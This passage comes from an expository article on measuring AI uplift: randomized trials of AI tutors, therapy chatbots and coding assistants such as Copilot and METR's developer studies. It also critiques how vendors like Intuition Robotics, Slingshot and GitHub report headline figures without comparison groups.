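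The first question of the next unit is a better test of learning, because the pupil has to answer it without assistance. On that question, LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), and a Bayesian analysis put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. So supervised LearnLM was probably better than the human tutors, and if not, it was probably only slightly worse. But the human tutors led hints by only 4.5 points. Combining the published intervals gives that lead a range of roughly −0.7 to 9.7, so there is some doubt that the human tutors improved performance on the next unit more than hints did.

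This trial effectively compares two ways of using human tutors, because the tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's messages. In 44% of those cases they were adjusting the pace, often because pupils were losing patience with LearnLM's questions. An unsupervised LearnLM might have annoyed more pupils and taught them less. Typing may have handicapped the human tutors. Pupils could also have a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next, so some of the benefit of each may have carried over, which would make the two look more alike.

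People often supervise the AI in this research. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, lists four recent trials, and in three the AI complemented people instead of replacing them.

Eedi and Google DeepMind designed a larger second trial. According to the launch notice, Eedi's *Launched*, it has 1,525 pupils in ten schools, lasts 12 weeks and uses a standardized maths test. It has four arms:

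- practice questions and recorded videos, with no tutor
- an AI tutor that has the question and the pupil's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with more information about the pupil
- a human tutor without AI

Eedi scheduled the results for summer 2026. The standardized test avoids one weakness of Kestin's trial, and the arm without a tutor checks assay sensitivity. But a human reviews every message in both AI arms. With about 380 pupils per arm, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier scores. Khanmigo's gain over ordinary remedial teaching was only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The trial might show that tutoring beats videos, but it probably can't show whether the AI tutor is slightly better or worse than the human one.

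### Which human is the fair comparison

The human was a different kind of opponent in each of these studies:

| Study | Who the human was | One to one? | Assigned by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoshani and colleagues (Kai) | Psychologist with about 20 students | No | Yes |
| Kestin's trial | Harvard lecturer using a proven method | No | Yes |
| LearnLM team and Eedi | Trained tutor, by chat | Yes | Yes |
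| Palmer and colleagues | Ordinary NHS therapists | Yes | No |

None of them randomly assigned people to either an unsupervised AI or a human working one to one, which is what many people will imagine when they hear that AI matches a tutor or therapist. It matters whether the comparison is a class or a tutor, because Potkalitsky cites a 2014 meta-analysis in which older tutoring software beat large-group teaching but only equalled individual human tutors.

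An expert is the right comparison when the claim is about how an AI compares with the best people, or when someone already has an expert and is thinking of switching. But an AI tutor that teaches less well than an excellent lecturer may still be better than the teaching most students get.

A typical practitioner is a better comparison for a school or clinic that would replace part of its service. Therapists in a trial often have extra training, close supervision and carefully selected patients, so a clinic may not be able to match their results. Palmer and colleagues' use of ordinary NHS records is therefore a strength, though it meant giving up random assignment.

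For an individual, the relevant comparison is a human they could see soon enough to matter. The patients in Meinert and colleagues' trial of Wysa were already waiting for NHS therapy, so a therapist was a real but delayed alternative. For someone facing a year's wait, the realistic comparison is the waiting list, plus whatever friends, books and free chatbots they turn to in the meantime. Most pupils have no tutor, so the written hint is a more realistic comparison for them, and supervised LearnLM beat it by 10 percentage points on the next unit.

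A program that helps each patient slightly less than a therapist would can still do more good in total if it reaches more people. Palmer and colleagues estimate that a typical course of NHS therapy for anxiety takes about eight appointments of 45 to 60 minutes, or roughly seven hours. With 1,000 hours of clinicians' time, a service could treat about 140 people face to face, each improving by 4.1 points more than if they had waited, or offer the program to about 620 people, each improving by 3.5 points more. The total benefit is nearly four times as large with the program. These figures come from a study without random assignment and leave out the staff who made the phone calls, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

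Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, argues that equal symptom scores would not make a chatbot and a therapist interchangeable. Therapists also treat people in crisis, people with several disorders at once, and people who want to change long-standing patterns in their relationships, whereas chatbot trials mostly recruit people with mild to moderate symptoms. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal, and Palmer and colleagues excluded people with more severe depression. A chatbot that does as well as a therapist with the remaining patients has matched only the easier part of the therapist's job. Kabrel also recommends follow-up of at least six to 12 months. The Kai trial followed students for three months after treatment, and Palmer and colleagues followed patients for one month.

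In their protocol, Shoshani and colleagues planned a second experiment that would randomly assign 164 students to Kai, individual counselling or a waiting list, about 55 per arm. At the main trial's precision, the interval for the difference in anxiety would extend about 1.2 points either way. To pass a margin of 1.8 points, Kai would have to come within about 0.6 points of the counsellors.

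## Coding assistants and the shrinking pool of work done without AI

Someone on a waiting list may get no help, but a programmer without an AI assistant still has years of training, a search engine and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. Many also have an editor that completes code as they type. A coding assistant has to improve on all of these to show a benefit. Comparing assistants with work done without AI is also getting harder. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, programmers did almost all their work without AI, so researchers could compare an assistant with ordinary work. Now many programmers use AI every day, and some refuse to take part in a study that asks them to stop.

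### Timing a single task

In the simplest experiment, researchers give everyone the same programming task, let half of them use AI, and time them all. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, did this in spring 2022 with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

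"The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity: Evidence from GitHub Copilot" describes an experiment in which 95 freelancers were hired through the website Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with higher pay for finishing sooner. Of these, 45 got Copilot, and the other 50 could use anything else, including web searches and Stack Overflow. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%). The averages leave out the 10 people with Copilot and the 15 without it who did not finish.

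In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a harder task, adding a message-logging service to existing code, which involved editing ten files they had not seen before. All the engineers learned to use three AI features of Google's code editor. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to work with the features on and half with them off.

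The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.038). But the AI arm happened to include a larger share of people who code at least five hours a day (44% against 28%), and they were faster anyway. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

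All three features were already available to Google's engineers, so the comparison group had to give up tools that some engineers were using. Losing a tool may slow people down more than never having had it. Other trials of set tasks have also found gains. *Dear Diary* (2024), a paper on a workplace trial of coding tools, cites a trial at ANZ Bank in which Copilot raised programmers' productivity by 42% on average.

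### Counting finished work in companies

Programmers rarely spend their days on one self-contained task, so other researchers measure how much ordinary work people finish. They often count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the main program.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses randomized trials of Copilot that three companies ran while deciding how widely to adopt it. The intervals below come from the paper's standard errors.

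| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Comparison arm | No Copilot for about eight months | No Copilot for five months | Teams that got Copilot up to six weeks later |
| Change in weekly pull requests | +27% (2% to 53%) | +18% (−19% to 55%) | +54% (−30% to 138%) |

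Combining the three trials, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot increased pull requests by 26% (6% to 46%). They also report a second trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a decrease, though with a huge margin of error, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

These percentages describe developers who took up Copilot because the company offered it to them. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried it, so the average gain from offering it was much smaller. Copilot was the only tool withheld from the comparison groups, and some of their members may have used ChatGPT in 2023.

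Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. By January 2024, 64% of them had adopted it, compared with 76% of the group that got it first.

Developers can also open more pull requests without getting more useful work done. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of successful attempts fell by 17%. That could mean they were accepting suggestions and then checking whether they worked. At Microsoft there was no sign of worse code, and reviewers approved a larger share of the changes.

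### Experienced developers on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, argue that writing a basic web server is unlike most programming, and that AI models have probably seen many similar examples in training. They also point out that developers with AI may write longer code or split the same work into more pull requests. To avoid these problems, their trial at the AI research organisation METR used real tasks and defined each one before deciding whether the developer could use AI.

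The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code is public, and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions:

- **AI allowed** (136 tasks): developers could use any AI tools, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.
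- **AI not allowed** (110 tasks): developers could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete. They could still use search engines, some of which use AI themselves.

Every developer worked in both conditions, and they mostly followed the rules. In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, developers used AI in about 84% of the tasks that allowed it and broke the ban in three of 54 recordings.

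Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted a 24% reduction, and afterward they still believed AI had reduced the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The recordings suggest why developers were slower with AI. They spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, presumably because the AI had less to tell them. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to test such explanations properly.

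| Trial | Participants | Work | What they had without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | A simple web server | Web search, Stack Overflow | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | A logging service | Google's usual tools, minus three AI features | 21% less time, not significant |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers at three companies | Their normal jobs | Everything except Copilot | 26% more pull requests |
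| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Their own projects | Search engines | 19% more time |

Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the difference between the Copilot and METR trial results to task complexity. This is plausible, but the comparison arms also differed a great deal. An assistant can do a lot for a freelancer starting an unfamiliar assignment, while someone who has maintained the same code for five years may be the hardest person to speed up. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their METR result to small or unfamiliar projects, where AI could help much more.

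Pooling such trials doesn't remove these differences. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomized trials. Seven of the 14 took place in laboratories, four in open-source projects and three in companies, and the tools varied too.

### When developers won't work without AI

AI coding tools improved quickly after METR's first trial, and more developers began using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can edit files and run commands by themselves. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

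With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. The estimate for the original developers changed from 19% more time to 18% less. That is a change of about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so it is probably not just chance. But six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second estimate, and those who returned may have differed from them.

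METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

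Suppose developers hold back a share *w* of their tasks. AI saves a share *h* of the time on those tasks and a share *r* on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, then:

true saving = (1 − *w*) × *r* + *w* × *h*

The trial measures the time AI saves only on the tasks developers don't hold back. If developers hold back 30% of their tasks, and AI saves 50% of the time on those and 4% on the others, the saving across all tasks is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 18%, but the trial's estimate would be 4%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers.

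This argument holds only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, they were badly wrong about AI's average effect. If their guesses about individual tasks were no better, *h* would equal *r*, and holding tasks back would not bias the result. They can probably tell to some extent, since an agent that finishes a 20-hour job in two hours is hard to misjudge, but the size of the bias is unknown.

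Other problems can push the estimate in either direction:

| What happens | Measured benefit of AI |
|---|---|
| Enthusiasts refuse to take part | Too low |
| Developers hold back tasks that suit AI | Too low |
| Developers abandon long tasks when they can't use AI | Too low |
| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Too low, if the trial counts the waiting time |
| Developers are out of practice at working without AI | Too high, compared with someone who never used AI |
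| The finished work differs in quality | Too high or too low |

The abandoned tasks were a real problem, and one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The effect of being out of practice is harder to judge, but Lobentanzer cites a study in which using AI impaired people's understanding of code and ability to debug it. If regular users lose some skill, a comparison group made up of them gets slower each year, and AI's measured benefit grows even if the tools stay the same.

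METR is considering several new designs, including a short, intensive experiment with higher pay and one that randomly assigns each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Under the second design, developers would have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise because each person would work in only one condition.

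### Which tasks to count

People also choose different work when they have AI. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, distinguishes three ways to measure the gain:

- **Old tasks:** how much faster can people do the work they would have done without AI?
- **New tasks:** how much faster can they do the work they choose now that they have AI?
- **Value:** how much more valuable is what they produce?

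In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day. Without AI, she spends an hour on each document and each pull request, and produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). Her new work would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes eight with it, a gain of 50%. The gain in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7.

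If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new tasks. The three gains differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In another of METR's examples, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Three accurate studies of the same engineer could therefore report very different benefits, depending on which gain they measured.

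The new-task figure is most misleading when people do things only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes, but she would never have spent the two days it would once have taken. Coding is also only part of most technical jobs, as Kwa (2026) notes about Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they used to.

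### Asking developers how much AI helps

The easiest alternative to a comparison arm is to ask people how long the work would have taken without AI. In Peng and colleagues' trial, Copilot users estimated on average that it had made them 35% more productive. People in the comparison arm, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35%, so the users' estimates may have reflected a general impression of AI more than their own experience.

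The developers' self-estimates were also too low. Finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 saves about 56% of the time, while a 35% gain in productivity would save only 26%. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit, so researchers can't correct self-estimates by a fixed amount.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median answers were that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. The speed estimate is higher because people count tasks they would not have done without AI.

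Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That was in the middle of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The respondents were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but there are reasons to doubt the survey figures:

- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code.
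- METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.
- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated it.

METR still thinks surveys are useful because they are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies. It suggests asking managers, who may judge the value of a team's work better than the people doing it.

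### Asking an AI model how long the work would take

Another approach is to have an AI model read the finished work and estimate how long a person would have needed without AI. Anthropic did this for 100,000 conversations with its model Claude, which estimated that AI had cut task time by 80%.

METR (2026) tried the method on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated from a summary of each session how long an experienced engineer would have needed. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting only ten-minute periods in which they typed something. The savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once.

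METR treats these figures as a rough upper bound on the gain in productivity. The model's time estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but this check covered only 34 sessions, and the model's estimate was longer in most of them. People also use Claude Code mainly for the tasks it suits. If a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, the gain for the whole day is (4 × 4 + 4) ÷ 8 = 2.5 times. This calculation still assumes that she would have done all the same work by hand without AI. For one staff member whose work METR checked, tasks accounting for 47% of the estimated time would not have been done without AI.

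Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated how long each pull request would take one engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. No one can work more than 24 hours in a day, so this looks like a direct sign that AI is helping. However, for the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no human estimates to check them against.

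The models might also overestimate how much work longer code took. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of predicted work when they could use AI. Epoch AI instructed the models in its analysis to consider difficulty as well as length, but if length still influenced them too much, the estimated hours would rise as AI wrote more of the code.

Errors in these estimates carry over into claims about the economy. In a note on task substitution, METR criticises Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Claude could raise total productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory multiplied the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, 11%, by the logarithm of the fivefold speedup that an 80% time saving implies (0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18). METR objects that the speedup applies to the requests people chose to send to Claude, not to all the work in the same category.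 Someone may translate a paragraph five times as fast with Claude and still do most of their translating at the old speed.

### Comparing new AI tools with older ones

If nobody wants to work without AI, researchers can compare a new tool with the AI people already have. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) did this at Microsoft, which introduced the command-line agents Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI to its engineers in early 2026. Engineers who adopted an agent merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain persisted over the four months of the study. They had already been using Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools.

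A company that already pays for Copilot needs this estimate. But the engineers chose whether to use an agent, so its accuracy depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between those who did and those who did not. Engineers who already submitted more pull requests were more likely to try Copilot CLI, as were those whose managers and colleagues used it. Engineers might also have started using an agent just as a busy project began, which would make the agent look more useful than it was.

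Multiplying the gains from successive tools is an unreliable way to estimate the total gain over working without AI. If Copilot raised output by 26% and agents raised it by another 24%, the total would be 1.26 × 1.24 ≈ 1.56, or 56%. But the 26% comes from developers at three companies in 2022 and 2023, and the 24% from Microsoft engineers in 2026. Any error in either figure carries over into the total, and a pull request written with an agent may not represent the same amount of work as one from 2022.

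### AI working alone

All of these trials compare programmers working with AI to programmers working without it. They show whether AI helps programmers, but not whether it could do the work alone. To test that, researchers would need to give the same tasks to an AI with no programmer involved.

Suppose a developer finishes 10 tasks a week alone and 13 with an agent. An ordinary trial, which compares developers working with and without the agent, would find a gain of three tasks regardless of how many the agent could finish by itself. If the agent could finish 6, the developer is contributing a lot. If it could finish 14, the developer is slowing it down, perhaps by rejecting good work.

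*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says there is little good data on how people and AI perform together, and that people and AI are both bad at estimating how long tasks take. The lack of data also affects safety policy. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many of the capability thresholds meant to trigger safety measures refer to AI increasing what people can do, without specifying whether those people already have AI.

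Becker and colleagues have preliminary results on agents working alone on the projects in their first trial. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, often got a task's main function right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Those agents could not have replaced the developers, but newer ones may come much closer. A fair test would have to hold the agents' work to the same standard as the developers' and count the time people spend reviewing and fixing it.

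## How vendors report results

Readers of a trial paper can look up what the comparison group received. Most buyers instead see the results in places like press releases, app store listings and company blogs, which often give one number without the comparison. The number is usually accurate, but it may not measure what the buyer wants to know.

### Symptom drops without the comparison arm

Dartmouth is a university, not a vendor, but its announcement of the Therabot trial shows how a report can leave out the comparison group's results. It reported that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. It mentioned the 104 people on the waiting list but not how much they improved.

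The missing figure for depression can be estimated. By the eighth week, the average score in the Therabot arm had fallen by 7.93 points, or 51%, so that arm must have started at about 15.5 (7.93 ÷ 0.51). The average score on the waiting list fell by 4.22 points. If that arm also started near 15.5, as random assignment makes likely, its average score fell by about 27%. The chatbot therefore contributed about 24 percentage points, a little less than half of the advertised 51%.

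Including the control group's results would have taken little space. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) gave the four-week drops in symptoms for both groups in one sentence. It also said the participants had reported their own symptoms, while Dartmouth called them "diagnosed".

Slingshot AI sells a mental health chatbot called Ash, and its main study had no comparison arm. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by d = 0.93 and anxiety by d = 0.79.

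Ash's 0.93 doesn't show that it works better than Therabot, whose d for depression was 0.62 after eight weeks. The 0.93 is a before-and-after change, while the 0.62 is what remains after subtracting the change in the waiting-list group. Ash's figure also includes regression to the mean, since people could join only if they scored 10 or more on the depression or anxiety scale. Other treatment may have contributed too. According to The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, 36.4% of users were taking psychiatric medication and 23.9% were in therapy.

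Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may reflect spontaneous recovery or placebo effects. They argue that it exceeds what other researchers have found in control groups, citing an average placebo effect of 0.28 for digital treatments and an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of therapy trials. This is a sensible check, but the result depends heavily on which studies' control groups are used for comparison.

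| Borrowed comparison | Improvement there, d | Left for Ash, d |
|---|---|---|
| Digital placebo figure cited by Hull and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Sham arms pooled by Hosono and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Control groups in therapy trials (16% improvement) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Hosono and colleagues' sham arms, diagnosed patients only | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Therabot's waiting list | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.08 to 0.23 |

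The figure in the third row is 16% of Ash users' average starting score of 15.45, or 2.5 points, divided by the standard deviation of 4.95. The last row has two figures for the waiting-list group's fall of 4.22 points, one divided by the spread of changes in the Therabot trial, about 6, and the other by 4.95.

Therabot's waiting-list group is arguably the closest match for Ash's participants. Both teams recruited Americans through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and the average depression score at the start was about 15.5 in both studies. Compared with that group, Ash added little benefit. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and subtracting one study's result from another's is much less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. The data fit a moderate effect about as well as a negligible one.

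In slides that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hosts on its website, Slingshot AI reported that 72% of Ash users became less lonely over ten weeks. If scores only fluctuated at random and nobody's score stayed the same, about half of the users would score lower on loneliness the second time, so zero is not the natural benchmark for that figure. The company has also called the app's effect on people's sense of connection "striking", according to a news report quoted by ClearHealthCosts (2026).

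### How 95% of people became a 95% reduction

ElliQ is a tabletop robot for older people from Intuition Robotics, an Israeli company. It starts conversations, plays music, and reminds people to drink water and take their medication. The best-known claim about it has changed over time:

- In August 2023, Andruszkiewicz (2023), in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's website, wrote that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents".
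- A month later, the acting head of New York State's Office for the Aging told Fortune (2023) that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness.
- In Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), this had become "a 95% reduction in loneliness".
- Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, repeated the 95% reduction in the magazine Entrepreneur.

The first two claims are about how many people felt better, and the last two are about how much better they felt. If 95% of users each became slightly less lonely, loneliness might have fallen by only 5%.

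Even the claim about how many people felt better has weak support. The company sent its survey to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 answered. Andruszkiewicz calls them a "randomized group", but picking people at random for a survey differs from assigning them at random to get a robot, and nobody without a robot took part.

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80% agreed or strongly agreed that the robot's presence made them feel less lonely. The company's chief executive is one of the researchers, but this figure is lower than the 95.9%, which probably includes people who agreed only somewhat. The question is also about how people feel when the robot is present, not whether they are less lonely than they used to be.

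Respondents had used the robot on more days than people who ignored the survey, so they may have liked it more. In the worst case, where none of the 105 people who did not reply felt any less lonely, the 80% becomes about 50% of those asked (138 of 278), and the 95.9% becomes 60%. The true share is probably in between. The robot itself presented the survey, so some people may have been reluctant to give a companion a bad review.

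Broadbent and colleagues also mention the New York figure, which comes from 107 people, some of whom had answered the company's earlier survey. They call for randomized trials that compare ElliQ with other ways of reducing loneliness.

### Results for the heaviest users

Companies often report results only for people who used a product as recommended. *The 5 Percent Problem*, an article by Laurence Holt in Education Next, criticised makers of maths software for this. Khan Academy reported an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for pupils who practised at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of pupils did so. Studies of three competing programs reported effects of 0.14 to 0.22, also among pupils who followed the recommendations.

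If the other 95.3% gained nothing, the average effect across all pupils would be 0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 standard deviations. The actual average is probably higher, because many of them practised a little. But a school that buys the program for everyone should expect an effect much closer to 0.012 than to 0.26, unless it can get pupils to practise more.

The 0.26 may not even be the effect on the pupils who practised. A keen pupil, or one with a well-organised teacher, is likely to practise more and would probably have improved more anyway. For heavy users:

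reported advantage = effect of practice + extra progress they would have made anyway

An intention-to-treat analysis of a randomized trial avoids this problem. Without random assignment, researchers have to estimate the second term, and Khan Academy's own researchers have done this with increasing care.

The headline result of Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) is that pupils who practised at least 30 minutes a week beat their projected growth by 26% to 38%. The projection came from national norms, and only 18,009 of the 329,957 pupils practised that much. The brief also compares pupils with themselves a year earlier, which removes the effect of traits that don't change, such as a lasting liking for maths. In that analysis, each extra hour of practice in a year was associated with an increase of 0.018 on a standardized index of growth. Raising practice by the recommended amount,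 about 18 hours a year, would add 0.33, but fewer than 1% of pupils raised it that much.

A pupil's motivation can change between years, though. Yamkovenko's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains how his team at Khan Academy dealt with this in a later study with Stanford University and the University of Toronto. They replaced each pupil's own practice time with the average for the rest of the class, so that a change in one pupil's motivation could not produce the result. If teaching had improved in general, reading scores should also have risen when a teacher used Khan Academy more for maths, but the team found no such link.

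Grimaldi reports in *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, a page on the company's blog, that on this stricter analysis, practising 30 minutes more a week adds 0.09 to 0.18 standard deviations. Pupils in the study practised only 10 to 15 minutes a week on average. If the gain is proportional to time, a typical pupil gained roughly 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations. That is a useful benefit from a cheap program, but much smaller than the 0.26 for heavy users.

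Other products' claims have similar conditions attached:

- **Ash.** In its App Store listing, Ash reports that 91% of users made progress towards their goals or met them, but only among people who talk to it "a few times a week or more". Users in the study by Hull and colleagues averaged about three sessions a week in the first six weeks, and about one every two weeks over the following months.
- **Duolingo's video calls.** Duolingo found that learners of English who practised speaking with an AI character improved more on a speaking test than learners who stuck to regular lessons. The learners with the AI used it at least twice a day.
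- **Duolingo's courses.** Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Finishing half of B1 on Duolingo comparable to five university semesters*, tested 340 learners who had completed seven units of Spanish or French. People who gave up earlier were not in the sample. Someone choosing between the app and a university course also needs to know how likely they are to finish each one.

A large effect on heavy users can matter to someone who knows they will be one, but most buyers cannot know this in advance.

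### Use reported as a benefit

Intuition Robotics explained its claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness by reporting that people interacted with its robot, ElliQ, more than 30 times a day and that 75% of the interactions related to well-being. These figures describe how people used the robot, not whether they became less lonely. Someone who talks to it 30 times a day might feel better as a result, or might talk to it that often because they are still lonely.

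A dull comparison makes it easier to show that people use a product more. Limbic's generative AI tool, for instance, kept people more engaged than digital workbooks did, but it did not reduce their anxiety or depression significantly more. Similarly, in the Japanese therapy course that So and colleagues tested, AI feedback kept more people from dropping out than neutral replies did, but it did not improve their depression any more.

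Usage is some evidence that an app helps people, because an app that nobody opens cannot help anyone. But a company that earns money from subscriptions benefits from usage even if the app doesn't help users, so readers have reason to look for a separate measure of how users fare.

### One task presented as a job

*Research*, GitHub's blog post about the Copilot experiment, reported that developers with the assistant finished 55% faster. It described the experiment fairly, giving the number of developers (95), the task (writing a web server in JavaScript) and the 95% confidence interval (21% to 89%).

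The later wording dropped most of this. GitHub's *Research* (2024), a post about Copilot at the consulting firm Accenture, begins by claiming that Copilot "helps developers code up to 55% faster". "Up to" makes an average from one experiment sound like a maximum, and "code" extends the result from one small task to programming in general. Cui and colleagues estimated an 18% rise in pull requests at Accenture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall.

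The 56% figure is also easy to misread as a gain in output. The Copilot users took about 56% less time, which means they worked about 2.3 times as fast on that task. But if a developer spends 30% of the week writing code, and all of that coding speeds up this much, the saving for the whole week would be 0.30 × 56% ≈ 17%.

The choice of measure causes a similar problem with AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot saved clinicians an average of five minutes per appointment. Lobentanzer compares this claim with a randomized trial with 238 doctors, in which DAX reduced the time spent on notes by 1.7% relative to usual practice, a result that was not statistically significant (the interval runs from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more).

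In another study he cites, doctors with DAX spent 4.5 minutes per patient on documentation, down from 5.3, but did more record-keeping after hours. The five-minute saving Microsoft reports would have removed nearly all the documentation time in that study. Microsoft's figure may cover more of the appointment than the notes, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A clinic would still need to know which minutes Microsoft counted and what it compared them with.

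### This year compared with an earlier one

Comparing results with those from an earlier year credits the product with the effects of everything else that changed in between. For example, Khan Academy's 2023 brief reports that growth in maths rose by an average of 0.5 on the standardized index from one school year to the next among 102,446 pupils who took the tests in both. The company attributes part of this increase to recovery from the pandemic.

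Pupils also practised on Khan Academy for an average of 1.1 hours more in the second year. At the company's estimate of 0.018 per hour, the extra practice would account for about 0.02 of the 0.5 difference between the yearly averages, or 4%. Showing only those averages alongside the rise in usage would have implied that practice explained the whole difference, overstating its contribution about 25 times over. Khan Academy instead adjusted for the year in its analysis.

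Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public compares the amount of code each engineer contributes with the 2024 level. The increase is partly due to better AI, but engineers may also be working on different projects, and the company may have changed how it divides up and reviews code.

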